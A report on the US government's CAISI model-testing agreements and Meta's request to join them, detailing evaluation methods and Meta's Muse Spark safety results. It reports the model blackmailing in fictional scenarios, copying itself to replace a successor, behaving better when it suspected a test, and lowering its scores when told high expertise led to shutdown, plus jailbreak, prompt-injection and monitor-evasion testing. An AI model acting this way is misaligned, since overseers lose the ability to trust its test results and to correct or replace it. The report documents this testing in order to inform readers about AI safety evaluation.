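# The US government's request that Meta submit its AI models for federal review (June 2026)

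## How the US government tests AI models, and what a company agrees to

On June 23, 2026, the New York Times reported that the Trump administration was pressing Meta to let the government test its AI models. The administration had made the request by email and wanted Meta to sign a voluntary agreement like those that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already accepted. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does the testing. It is an office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards.

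### Why test a model before its release

The agreements cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models on vast amounts of text and code, and the models develop abilities that nobody specifically programmed. The same model can draft letters, find a flaw in a program, or explain a laboratory procedure. Its developer learns how well it does these things mostly by testing it.

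Before release, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to block them. How effective these safeguards are depends on how the model is released. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's services, so the developer can tighten a filter or withdraw the model if something goes wrong. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, called weights, and run the model on their own machines. They can then remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model. The developer therefore needs to know about any dangerous ability before releasing the weights, because it can do little about it afterwards.

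Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, the company's account of its own agreement, gives a reason for the government to do this early testing. It says that Microsoft tests its models in many ways itself, but that testing for national security risks depends on knowledge only government institutions have. Microsoft had just signed the agreement and had good reason to speak well of it. But the point is hard to dispute for weapons, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret and only people with a clearance can write the questions or grade the answers.

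CAISI's founding instructions, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, direct it towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." Cybersecurity risk is the easiest to measure, because a computer can check whether a model has broken into a test system. Biological and chemical risks are harder, since no evaluator will let a test run through to a finished weapon. Testers instead ask sensitive questions and grade the replies, but this doesn't show how much further a real person would get with the model's help than without it. Specialists call that difference "uplift", and CAISI was still working out how to measure it in late 2026. NIST requested public comment on a draft guide to the subject in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on November 24.

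Under the same instructions, CAISI also assesses foreign models. It looks for security holes and hidden malicious behavior, and measures how far the models trail American ones.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The office began as the US AI Safety Institute. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to its creation, and it started work inside NIST that November, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024).

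Its first agreements with developers date from August 29, 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced separate memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, under which each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after launch. The parties would also jointly research how to evaluate and reduce risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart in giving the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memorandums as not legally binding.

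The two partnerships date to August 2024, as NIST's notice from that month shows. Some accounts date them to 2025, perhaps because two announcements from that year describe the same partnerships under the office's new name: NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 12, 2025).

On June 3, 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that Secretary Howard Lutnick would turn the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick presented this as a break with the past, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." The center was given the added task of resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Its duties still included the core of the old institute's work, which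 was making voluntary agreements with AI developers and leading evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security.

CAISI then renegotiated the two Biden-era agreements. NIST has not said when, but it gave the reason as bringing them into line with Lutnick's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI are "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", and MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reported the same. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* instead describes the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as the renegotiated ones. That seems to be a misreading, as NIST called those three agreements new.

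The agreements date from May 5, 2026, and brought the number of participating companies to five. According to Axios, the announcement came a day after news that the White House was considering an executive order on reviewing new models. That idea led to the order President Trump signed on June 2.

CAISI existed only because a commerce secretary had announced it, and another secretary could presumably remake it, as Lutnick had remade its predecessor. A draft bill of June 16, 2026 from the House Science Committee (2026) would put a similar body into law by requiring the Commerce Department to establish the Center for AI Security and Innovation within 60 days of enactment.

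The office was still called CAISI during the dispute with Meta in the summer, but it has since changed its name again. Its NIST page, now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists almost the same duties as in 2025. NASA has also adopted the term "super intelligence" in its communications, and its page *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024; updated November 2026) cites Executive Order 14434 of September 29, 2026 as the reason.

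### What a CAISI agreement provides

The fullest public description of the terms is in a short NIST notice of May 5, 2026, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The notice announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but it describes the agreements with all the frontier developers together.

A company's basic commitment is to let the government evaluate a model before the public can use it, which is called pre-deployment evaluation. The company does not have to hand over the model's weights. When CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared a Chinese model with several American ones, the testers used the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, sending requests and reading the replies much as a business customer would.

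The models that testers examine may differ from the ones customers use. Developers "frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards", according to NIST. Testers learn very little about what a model can do if it refuses to answer. Its abilities still matter, because somebody may later find a way past the refusals or steal the model. Testers therefore want to measure the abilities and the safeguards separately.

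"Reduced" can mean a fairly modest change. CAISI distinguishes between system-level safeguards, which sit around the model, such as a separate program that scans conversations for dangerous topics and cuts them off, and model-level safeguards, which are refusals trained into the model itself. For the capability tests in that comparison, CAISI used versions of the American models with the system-level safeguards switched off and the model-level safeguards still active. NIST's notice shows that developers sometimes remove safeguards altogether, but not how often or which companies do so.

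The agreements also support testing in classified environments. This expands the role of the office, which was instructed in 2025 to lead unclassified evaluations. Nextgov/FCW reported that the models "will be tested" in classified settings, but NIST's notice only describes the agreements as allowing such tests and does not commit every model to one.

Evaluators from across the government may take part in CAISI's tests and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from different agencies that CAISI convenes to deal with AI and national security. The notice doesn't list the member agencies. The U.S. Department of Commerce had earlier told CAISI to coordinate with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. A company that signs should therefore expect agencies other than NIST, where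 CAISI is based, to be involved in testing its model.

After a model launches, the government continues to assess it and does joint research with the company. For example, Microsoft and NIST agreed to develop methods for adversarial assessment, which means deliberately probing a system for ways it can be misused or fail. They also agreed to build shared datasets and procedures that other testers can repeat. Microsoft compares this testing to stress tests of airbags and brakes.

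By May 5, 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not break that number down by company or separate the tests done before release from those done after. Very few of the results are public. The CAISI evaluations named in NIST's running list of the office's notices are of Chinese models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, and they use American models for comparison. Outsiders mostly cannot tell what the government found when it tested an unreleased American model under an agreement, or whether the developer changed anything as a result.

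### What the agreements leave out

NIST's notice mentions no power to block or delay a release, and no duty on the company to fix what the testers find. It says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", and the word "voluntary" seems deliberate. Based on this description, a company could release a model the day after receiving an alarming test result.

As far as is known, the texts of the agreements are not public. NIST announced agreements in 2024 and again in 2026 without publishing them, and Microsoft's post about its own agreement does not reproduce the terms. Outsiders therefore don't know several terms that a company's lawyers would want to settle, including how many days before launch a company must submit a model, which agencies may see the results, whether the company may publish them, and whether either side can withdraw at will. NIST's only hint is that the agreements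 "were drafted with the flexibility required to rapidly respond to continued AI advancements", which could reassure or worry a company, depending on who gets to use that flexibility.

Industry groups liked the arrangement. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, told Nextgov/FCW that CAISI was the right part of government to do this work and to bring companies together "on a voluntary basis". Companies could be expected to prefer tests without consequences, but there is also a real argument for such tests. A developer that risks a veto has a motive to show the government as little as it can, and the most useful parts of these agreements, early access and versions without safeguards, depend on how willingly the company cooperates. The argument against is that finding a danger does little good if nobody has to act on it. Which argument is stronger depends on how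 companies behave after a bad result, and the evaluations that would show this are unpublished.

### A worked example: GLM-5.2

The published evaluations show how CAISI works. One of the most detailed covers GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. CAISI finished its assessment on July 8 and published it on July 17, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

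The testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on their own cloud servers with the settings Z.ai recommends. To check that their setup had not weakened the model, they reran two tests on which Z.ai had published scores and got the same results. They then ran GLM-5.2 on a set of benchmarks, which are standard collections of tasks with fixed scoring, and compared it with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

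Two of the benchmarks, ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, measure hacking ability. ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws, since fixed, in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code. The model gets the flawed version and the fix, and its score depends on how powerful an attack it can build, from a simple crash up to full control. CTF-Archive consists of 285 difficult puzzles from a university's security training platform. PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps secret, tests how well a model can rewrite a working program in another programming language. The table shows some of the scores CAISI reported, in percent.

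| Benchmark | Subject | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | hacking | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 | not tested |
| CTF-Archive | hacking | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 32 (estimate) |
| PortBench | software | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 43.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | software | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 73.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | science | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 90.4 |
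| OTIS-AIME 2025 | mathematics | 98.6 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 97.1 |

The models score almost the same in the bottom two rows. All of them can do advanced high school mathematics and answer graduate-level science questions. They differ more in hacking and on the secret software test, where Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 score nearly twice as high as GLM-5.2.

PortBench's secrecy matters because a public benchmark's tasks, or even their answers, may have been in a model's training data. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports a similar gap between a developer's results and the government's. DeepSeek's model was about two months behind the American frontier by the company's own figures and about eight months behind by CAISI's.

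To arrive at a figure like "eight months", CAISI first has to boil many scores down to one. It borrows a method from the marking of school exams, item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A computer looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the observed successes and failures, which in the GLM-5.2 assessment came from 15 benchmarks and 35 models. Under this formula, the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θᵢ − δⱼ), so a given gain in ability multiplies the odds on every task by the same factor. CAISI scales ability so that a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. In the DeepSeek evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)),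 so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI can then look up when an American model first reached the same level. For this comparison, it defines a frontier model more strictly than usual, as one with a higher estimated ability than any earlier model from the same country. Overall, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, so GLM-5.2 was about six months behind. In hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, so it was about four months behind.

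There are several reasons to be cautious about these numbers. A single ability score doesn't show that a model is better at some tasks than others, which is partly why CAISI fits a separate score for hacking. The results also depend on how the tests are set up. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software repair, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, tools and the amount of computation allowed. Bias is also a concern, because CAISI has orders to promote American technology and is grading that technology's Chinese competitors. The best protection against this is to commit to a set of benchmarks before seeing the results, which NIST says CAISI did when it evaluated DeepSeek.

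CAISI tested the safeguards of GLM-5.2 separately. The model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even when the testers added well-known phrasings designed to get around refusals. But it never refused when they gave it attack-building tasks with no stated bad purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, since they cover only what someone can achieve by asking. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can alter it to remove the refusals.

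Benchmarks of separate tasks don't show whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish, so testers use a cyber range, a mock computer network with built-in weaknesses. In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's model Kimi K3 on a range that imitates a company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that, on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the strongest American models got to between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The mock network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company with active defenders would be a harder target.

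CAISI needed no agreement with Z.ai for its work on GLM-5.2 because the weights were on a public website. For comparison, it ran two American models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with their system-level safeguards off. This required the developers' help because the public could use those models only with the safeguards on. Without such help, a government that wants to test a closed model has to wait for the launch and then use the public version.

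With an open-weight model, an agreement mainly gives testers earlier access, since they could download the same weights as everyone else on the day of release. Kimi K3 was an intermediate case, because Moonshot put it into service on July 16 but planned to publish the weights later, by July 27. The British and American testers published their findings on July 23. They ran only a selective set of tests, which NIST attributed to the way the model was hosted, and they based the model's overall hacking score on a single benchmark.

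## Meta's models and its own safety testing before the request

Anyone could download and test Meta's main AI models until April 8, 2026, when Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. After that, outside testers depended on Meta for the kind of access that the CAISI agreements provide.

### From Llama to Muse Spark

Meta released the weights of its earlier models, called Llama, so outside developers could run and modify them for free. In a submission to the UK AI Safety Summit, Meta (2023) defended this openness partly on safety grounds, arguing that thousands of open-source contributors help find and reduce risks more quickly. It added that open licenses do not suit every model.

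The Llama models of 2023 and 2024 were highly successful, according to Fortune (2025), but Llama 4 flopped in April 2025. Critics thought Meta had rushed the release and was falling behind open-source rivals such as DeepSeek. Another Fortune article (2025) reported in June that Meta had still not released Llama 4 Behemoth, the most powerful version, which it had previewed in April.

Meta then reorganized its AI work. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for a 49% nonvoting stake in the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as its first chief AI officer. Wang took charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, whose first model was Muse Spark. In *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, Kahn (2026) described the model as even more proprietary than rivals' paid models. The public could use it only through the Meta AI assistant,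 and Meta offered direct developer access only to selected partners. The company said it hoped to open-source future versions.

At release, Muse Spark was competitive but rarely the best. It scored 89.5% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, while Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 92.7% and 94.3%. It beat all three on HealthBench Hard, a medical test. It was weak at programming, scoring 59.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. The lowest score among the three rivals was 65.4%. Meta acknowledged the gap in coding and called Muse Spark "small and fast by design", the first in a series that would include larger models.

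These are Meta's own figures. Kahn recalls that Meta admitted raising Llama 4's published scores by using specialized versions that it never released. That is a good reason for someone outside Meta to check its figures, including those on safety.

### The Advanced AI Scaling Framework

The day before the launch, Meta replaced its rules for handling dangerous models, the February 2025 "Frontier AI Framework", with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The new framework applies to new models that are likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than Meta's existing ones, and to any model that took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train.

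The framework covers three areas of risk: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control, which Meta added in 2026. Loss of control means people can no longer direct, modify or shut down an AI system and have no feasible way to regain that ability. In each area, Meta first names the catastrophes it wants to prevent. It then identifies "threat scenarios" that could lead to them, such as a small group with modest skills mastering the laboratory work for a biological weapon, and tests whether the model has the abilities such a scenario would require.

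Meta assigns a risk level before it adds safeguards, and the level determines what it may do next.

| Risk level | When a model reaches it | What Meta may do | Rule in the 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | It could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Deploy | Release |
| High | Its deployment could substantially contribute to one | Deploy once safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower | Do not release |
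| Critical | Its further development could substantially contribute to one, or its deployment could uniquely enable one and safeguards cannot prevent this | Continue development only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels; deploy only once safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower | Stop |

Under the revision, a model can reach the upper two levels if it is a material factor in a threat scenario. The main standard used to be whether it would "uniquely enable" one, so more models should now qualify. But the consequences are milder, because permission to go ahead with safeguards has replaced "Stop" and "Do not release." Meta made this change one day before it released Muse Spark, which it rated "high" without safeguards. It is hard to tell whether the old rules would have held the model back, since the standard for the upper levels was different too.

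Two executives, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk, make the decisions. As chief AI officer, Wang therefore helped decide whether a model from his own lab was safe to release. Meta's board oversees compliance in general, and outside experts can advise, but nobody outside the company has a vote.

### What Meta found in its tests

Meta announced a safety report on launch day in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The full document, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, is dated April 28, so outsiders may have waited 20 days for the complete results.

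The most serious finding was that Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would substantially contribute to a chemical or biological attack, so it rated the model "high". On tests of practical laboratory problems in virology, the model scored well above human experts. Meta and the British company Faculty also wrote 44 tasks covering steps that would normally stop or delay an attacker. Meta ran these on isolated computers, using a version of the model that had not had alignment training, which teaches a model to behave safely. This version still refused some tasks, so Meta added instructions designed to override the refusals. Another AI model then graded the answers against experts' scoring sheets, and an answer that earned at least half the points counted as "possibly enabling". Muse Spark reached that mark on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of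 13 tasks about planning and carrying out an attack.

It is unclear how much such answers would help a real attacker. Meta concedes that its experts disagreed about what should count as success. It also gave the model no tools or internet access, so the scores probably understate what a full system could do. A leading open-weight model, which Meta does not name, did about as well, with 8, 9 and 12 tasks, so somebody who wanted this kind of help could download that model instead of using Muse Spark.

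Meta responded to the "high" rating with safeguards, including refusals, monitoring of users over time and ways to deter persistent misuse. The table gives some of Meta's published results, in percent. The first two rows are for the finished Meta AI assistant, and the others are for Muse Spark without the assistant's additional protections.

| Test | What the score measures | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
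|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER | dangerous biology requests refused | 98.0 | 75.4 | 95.4 | 59.2 |
| Chemical agents | dangerous chemistry requests refused | 99.4 | 88.4 | 97.6 | 96.6 |
| StrongREJECT v2 | harmful requests that succeeded after repeated attacks | 44.6 | 37.6 | 31.7 | 81.7 |
| MASK | honest answers under pressure to lie | 89.1 | 90.3 | 83.4 | 44.1 |
| Agentic Misalignment | scenarios in which the model took a harmful action | 47.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 51.4 |

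The refusal rates are far above Meta's own minimum, which is 80% on BioTIER. The comparison with rivals is not entirely fair, because Meta tested its own finished product but reached the other models through business interfaces, which may lack some of the protections in their consumer apps.

A bigger concern is that a determined user may get past the safeguards. On BioTIER, Meta tried five well-known tricks for getting around refusals, all fixed templates, and its assistant still refused between 93% and 99% of the time. For StrongREJECT v2, a set of 202 harmful requests on many subjects, Meta also used an AI attacker that talks to the model for several turns and adjusts its approach after each failure. By the end of that series of attacks, 52% of the requests had succeeded against the Meta AI assistant. The assistant did worse than the bare model because the product's instructions made it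 more willing to comply. Meta reports no adaptive attacks like this on its biological and chemical refusal tests, and lists them as something to investigate. The 98% figure is therefore little evidence of how the assistant would respond to people who keep trying after a refusal.

The safeguards also depend on Muse Spark staying closed, so Meta's finding of "moderate or lower" risk after safeguards would not carry over to a downloadable version. Meta did not consider the possibility that someone would retrain the model to remove its refusals, because users have no access to the weights. Under the framework, it would have to do so before an open-weight release.

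Meta was less worried about hacking. The framework starts with simple puzzles, and a model that solves fewer than 75% of them in every category, within ten attempts, needs no further testing. Muse Spark solved 79% of Cybench, a public set of 40 puzzles, so it went on to harder tests. The security company Irregular gave it 27 challenges that each call for a single type of attack, and it solved 19. Irregular then gave it ten simulated attacks across several connected machines, and it completed none of them in 20 attempts at each. In some scenarios it gained initial access through a well-known technique, but it consistently failed to move from one machine to the next.

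It also trailed the best models at finding flaws in real software. On CyberGym, a test of this skill, it succeeded 43.5% of the time, compared with a published 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. Differences in test setups can distort such comparisons, but Opus 4.6 scored even higher, at 72.2%, when Meta ran it in its own setup. Meta rated the hacking risk "moderate or lower", which seems right on this evidence.

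To assess the risk of loss of control, Meta tested whether the model could speed up AI research so much that safety testing fell behind, or evade the systems that monitor it. The model fell well short on both. It earned a medal in 15.8% of attempts at a set of machine learning competitions, compared with the 60% at which Meta becomes concerned. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can finish an assigned job while secretly carrying out a second one, it did both undetected 8.8% of the time. That rate fell below 2% when the monitor could also read the model's reasoning.

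Test results on Muse Spark's tendency to act harmfully were less reassuring than those on its abilities. The Agentic Misalignment test puts a model in charge of a fictional company's email and threatens its goal or its continued operation. The scenarios leave the model no ethical way to protect itself, and the harmful options include blackmail. Muse Spark took a harmful action in 47.7% of the scenarios, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The framework gives 50% as an example of the highest rate Meta would accept, although that limit applies only once a model reaches certain abilities. In another artificial scenario, designed by the testing organization Apollo Research, Muse Spark often copied itself to a new server and replaced its successor when strongly prompted to achieve its goal.

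Meta's scientists also used PropensityBench, which measures how often models choose dangerous tools under pressure, and the results were more favorable. University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* reports that Muse Spark was less inclined to choose such tools than other leading models. The university helped create the test and is promoting it, but the result is still a reason not to judge a model's inclinations by a single benchmark. Meta points out that Muse Spark does not work as an independent agent inside Meta AI. However, the model's low rating for loss of control is based mainly on what it cannot do, and Meta was already planning more capable models.

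### Whether the model behaved differently because it recognized a test

All these results are reliable only if the model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use, and Apollo Research found reason to doubt that. When Apollo tested whether Muse Spark would deceive or defy its developers, the model showed the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" Apollo had ever observed. It often identified a scenario as a test, sometimes mentioned Apollo by name, and reasoned that it should therefore behave well.

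After its own tests of Muse Spark's behavior, Meta used an AI classifier to search the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test. Meta then compared the answers with and without those signs. It reported a statistically significant difference in 3 of 20 evaluations, and in all three the model did better when it suspected a test. For example, when asked about missing images, it made something up 14% of the time if it suspected a test and 32% of the time if it did not.

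The figure of 3 in 20 may understate the problem. Meta could compare answers with and without suspicion in only about half of the 20 evaluations, because the model showed no awareness in the rest. Some of the comparisons were also too small to reveal much. In one evaluation, only three answers expressed suspicion. The method also misses any suspicion that the model does not write down. The figure could also overstate the problem, since Meta warns that something else might explain both the suspicion and the better behavior.

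None of the three evaluations concerned dangerous abilities, and Meta concluded that the effect did not change its decision to release the model. In the chemical and biological ability tests, at most 2.1% of the model's answers expressed suspicion. But when Meta told the model that earlier versions had been shut down for showing too much expertise, its scores on those subjects fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points, with a clear drop on two of six question sets. The average drop was small, but it means that a model can show less knowledge than it has when given a reason to.

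A suspicion of being tested appeared in 17.6% of Muse Spark's answers on published tests, but in only 1.0% of its answers on Meta's unpublished ones. Meta suggests that the model's training data may have included information about the published tests, or that Meta's own scenarios were more realistic. If the first explanation is right, testers have another reason to keep their questions secret, as CAISI does with PortBench.

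### Who tested the model besides Meta

Several outside organizations ran their own tests. Apollo Research studied deception and resistance to oversight, and Irregular studied hacking. Scale AI measured resistance to harmful requests, and HandshakeAI had people try to talk the assistant into breaking its rules. GraySwan tested whether instructions hidden in material that a model reads could hijack it, and found Muse Spark more vulnerable than the other models it evaluated. Other organizations helped Meta design tests or interpret the results, including SecureBio, Faculty, Deloitte and Frontier Design for biological and chemical risks and Charlemagne Labs for online fraud.

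Meta owned nearly half of Scale AI, so Scale AI was hardly independent, but it still rated Muse Spark riskier than Claude Opus 4.6. Muse Spark's average risk score was 20.3, compared with 13.0 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 29.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where lower is better. HandshakeAI's testers tried 58 times to get past the assistant's rules and succeeded 9 times. After Meta made changes, the testers retried 34 lines of attack that had worked on earlier versions, and 2 still worked.

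Meta does not credit any government body with a role in its tests for chemical, biological, hacking or loss-of-control risks. But it reported its Cybench results separately partly because CAISI and its British counterpart use that test, and it set up one biology test to match what the two institutes had done in 2024.

Yet Meta accepts in a footnote to its framework that private experts are not always enough. It writes that identifying threats for certain types of catastrophic risk "will necessarily include working with government officials", because they have the specific knowledge needed. A month later, Microsoft gave much the same reason for signing its CAISI agreement.

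### Meta's earlier promises to governments

Meta later kept its distance from voluntary arrangements, but in July 2023 it signed the AI commitments that the Biden White House had negotiated with leading developers. In its submission to the UK summit that October, Meta called them an "important first step" and said they reflected things it had been doing for years. One commitment was to work towards sharing information with governments and other companies about "dangerous or emergent capabilities". As evidence that it was doing so, Meta cited the research paper and guides it had published with Llama 2. It had also submitted Llama 2 to a public hacking event in Las Vegas, where more than 2,500 people probed models from several companies. Meta's own weapons tests of Llama 2 had produced only "marginal" findings, whereas it gave Muse Spark a "high" rating less than three years later.

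In May 2024 Meta signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. The signatories promised to publish thresholds for unacceptable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Meta cited these commitments as the basis for its first framework, published in February 2025. The 2026 version drops the word "Stop", but still allows further development of a critical-risk model only if the risk is acceptable. Meta itself judges whether the risk is acceptable, so whether this version fully honors the Seoul promise depends on how strictly Meta applies that condition.

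Meta took a different approach with the European Union. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, covering transparency, copyright and, for the most advanced models, safety and security. Signing was voluntary, but the code offered companies a recognized way to show that they were meeting mandatory duties under the EU's AI Act.

On July 18, 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on LinkedIn that the company would not sign the code. He said it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond what the AI Act required. He also argued that it would slow the development and release of advanced models in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta was still subject to the Act, so it had to find another way to prove that it complied.

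## From a proposed 90-day review to the order of June 2, 2026

When Meta turned down the European code in July 2025, the Trump administration shared its dislike of AI regulation. President Trump had revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. Weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would be won "by building" and not "by hand-wringing about safety". Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* cited that line when the policy changed. But by the spring of 2026, the White House was drafting plans to examine new models before their release.

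### The alarm over Mythos Preview

The main reason was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in early April 2026. It can find well-hidden flaws in software and work out how to exploit them, which makes an attack much quicker to prepare. Anthropic says the model has found thousands of flaws (SiliconANGLE, 2026). TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* mentions flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and in the core of Linux, which runs many of the world's servers.

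An ability like this favors whoever gets it first. A bank with early access to the model can repair flaws in its software before a criminal uses the same model to break in. Anthropic therefore kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected companies through Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) named Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase among the members. The June order later took much the same approach, but gave the government access first.

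About a week before the release, Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with technology executives about the security of AI models. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) lists the heads of Anthropic, Alphabet, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security companies, and heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* adds Elon Musk of xAI. Neither list includes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. On April 7, Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned Wall Street leaders to the Treasury to make sure banks were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

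The administration also wanted to use the model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that officials were seeking wider access to the model when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited the White House on April 17.

Anthropic's caution could not solve the problem alone, because other developers were catching up. Axios wrote in early May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos. CAISI's later scores partly support this, since GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos on one of CAISI's two hacking benchmarks and worse on the other.

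### Which companies heard about the plans

In the last week of April, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director held two meetings about the security risks of advanced models, one with technology and cybersecurity companies and one with trade groups. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* reported that the office was also discussing a framework under which the Pentagon would test models before federal, state and local governments used them. One of Axios' sources said that work had begun before Mythos was released, so the model may have sped up a policy change already under way.

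On May 4, the New York Times reported that the administration was considering an executive order on AI. The order would create a working group of officials and technology executives to design oversight, possibly including a formal government review of new models. White House officials had described some of the plans to executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the week before, according to a summary of the report in Bloomberg's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026). CAISI announced its three new agreements on May 5.

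More briefings followed two weeks later, just before the planned signing. Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and the startup Reflection AI as participants in a May 19 meeting. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the White House briefed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and trade groups that week.

None of these reports names Meta, but some of their lists are openly incomplete, and Meta could have learned the details from a trade group. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House invited the leaders of Meta, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft to the signing. There is no public evidence that Meta took part in the earlier talks.

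### Whether the May draft was mandatory

Accounts of the plan differ partly because the plan changed. Officials at first considered compulsory review. Mitchell reported in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (2026) that an earlier draft would have required developers to give the government early access. Some officials wanted to make review a condition of government contracts.

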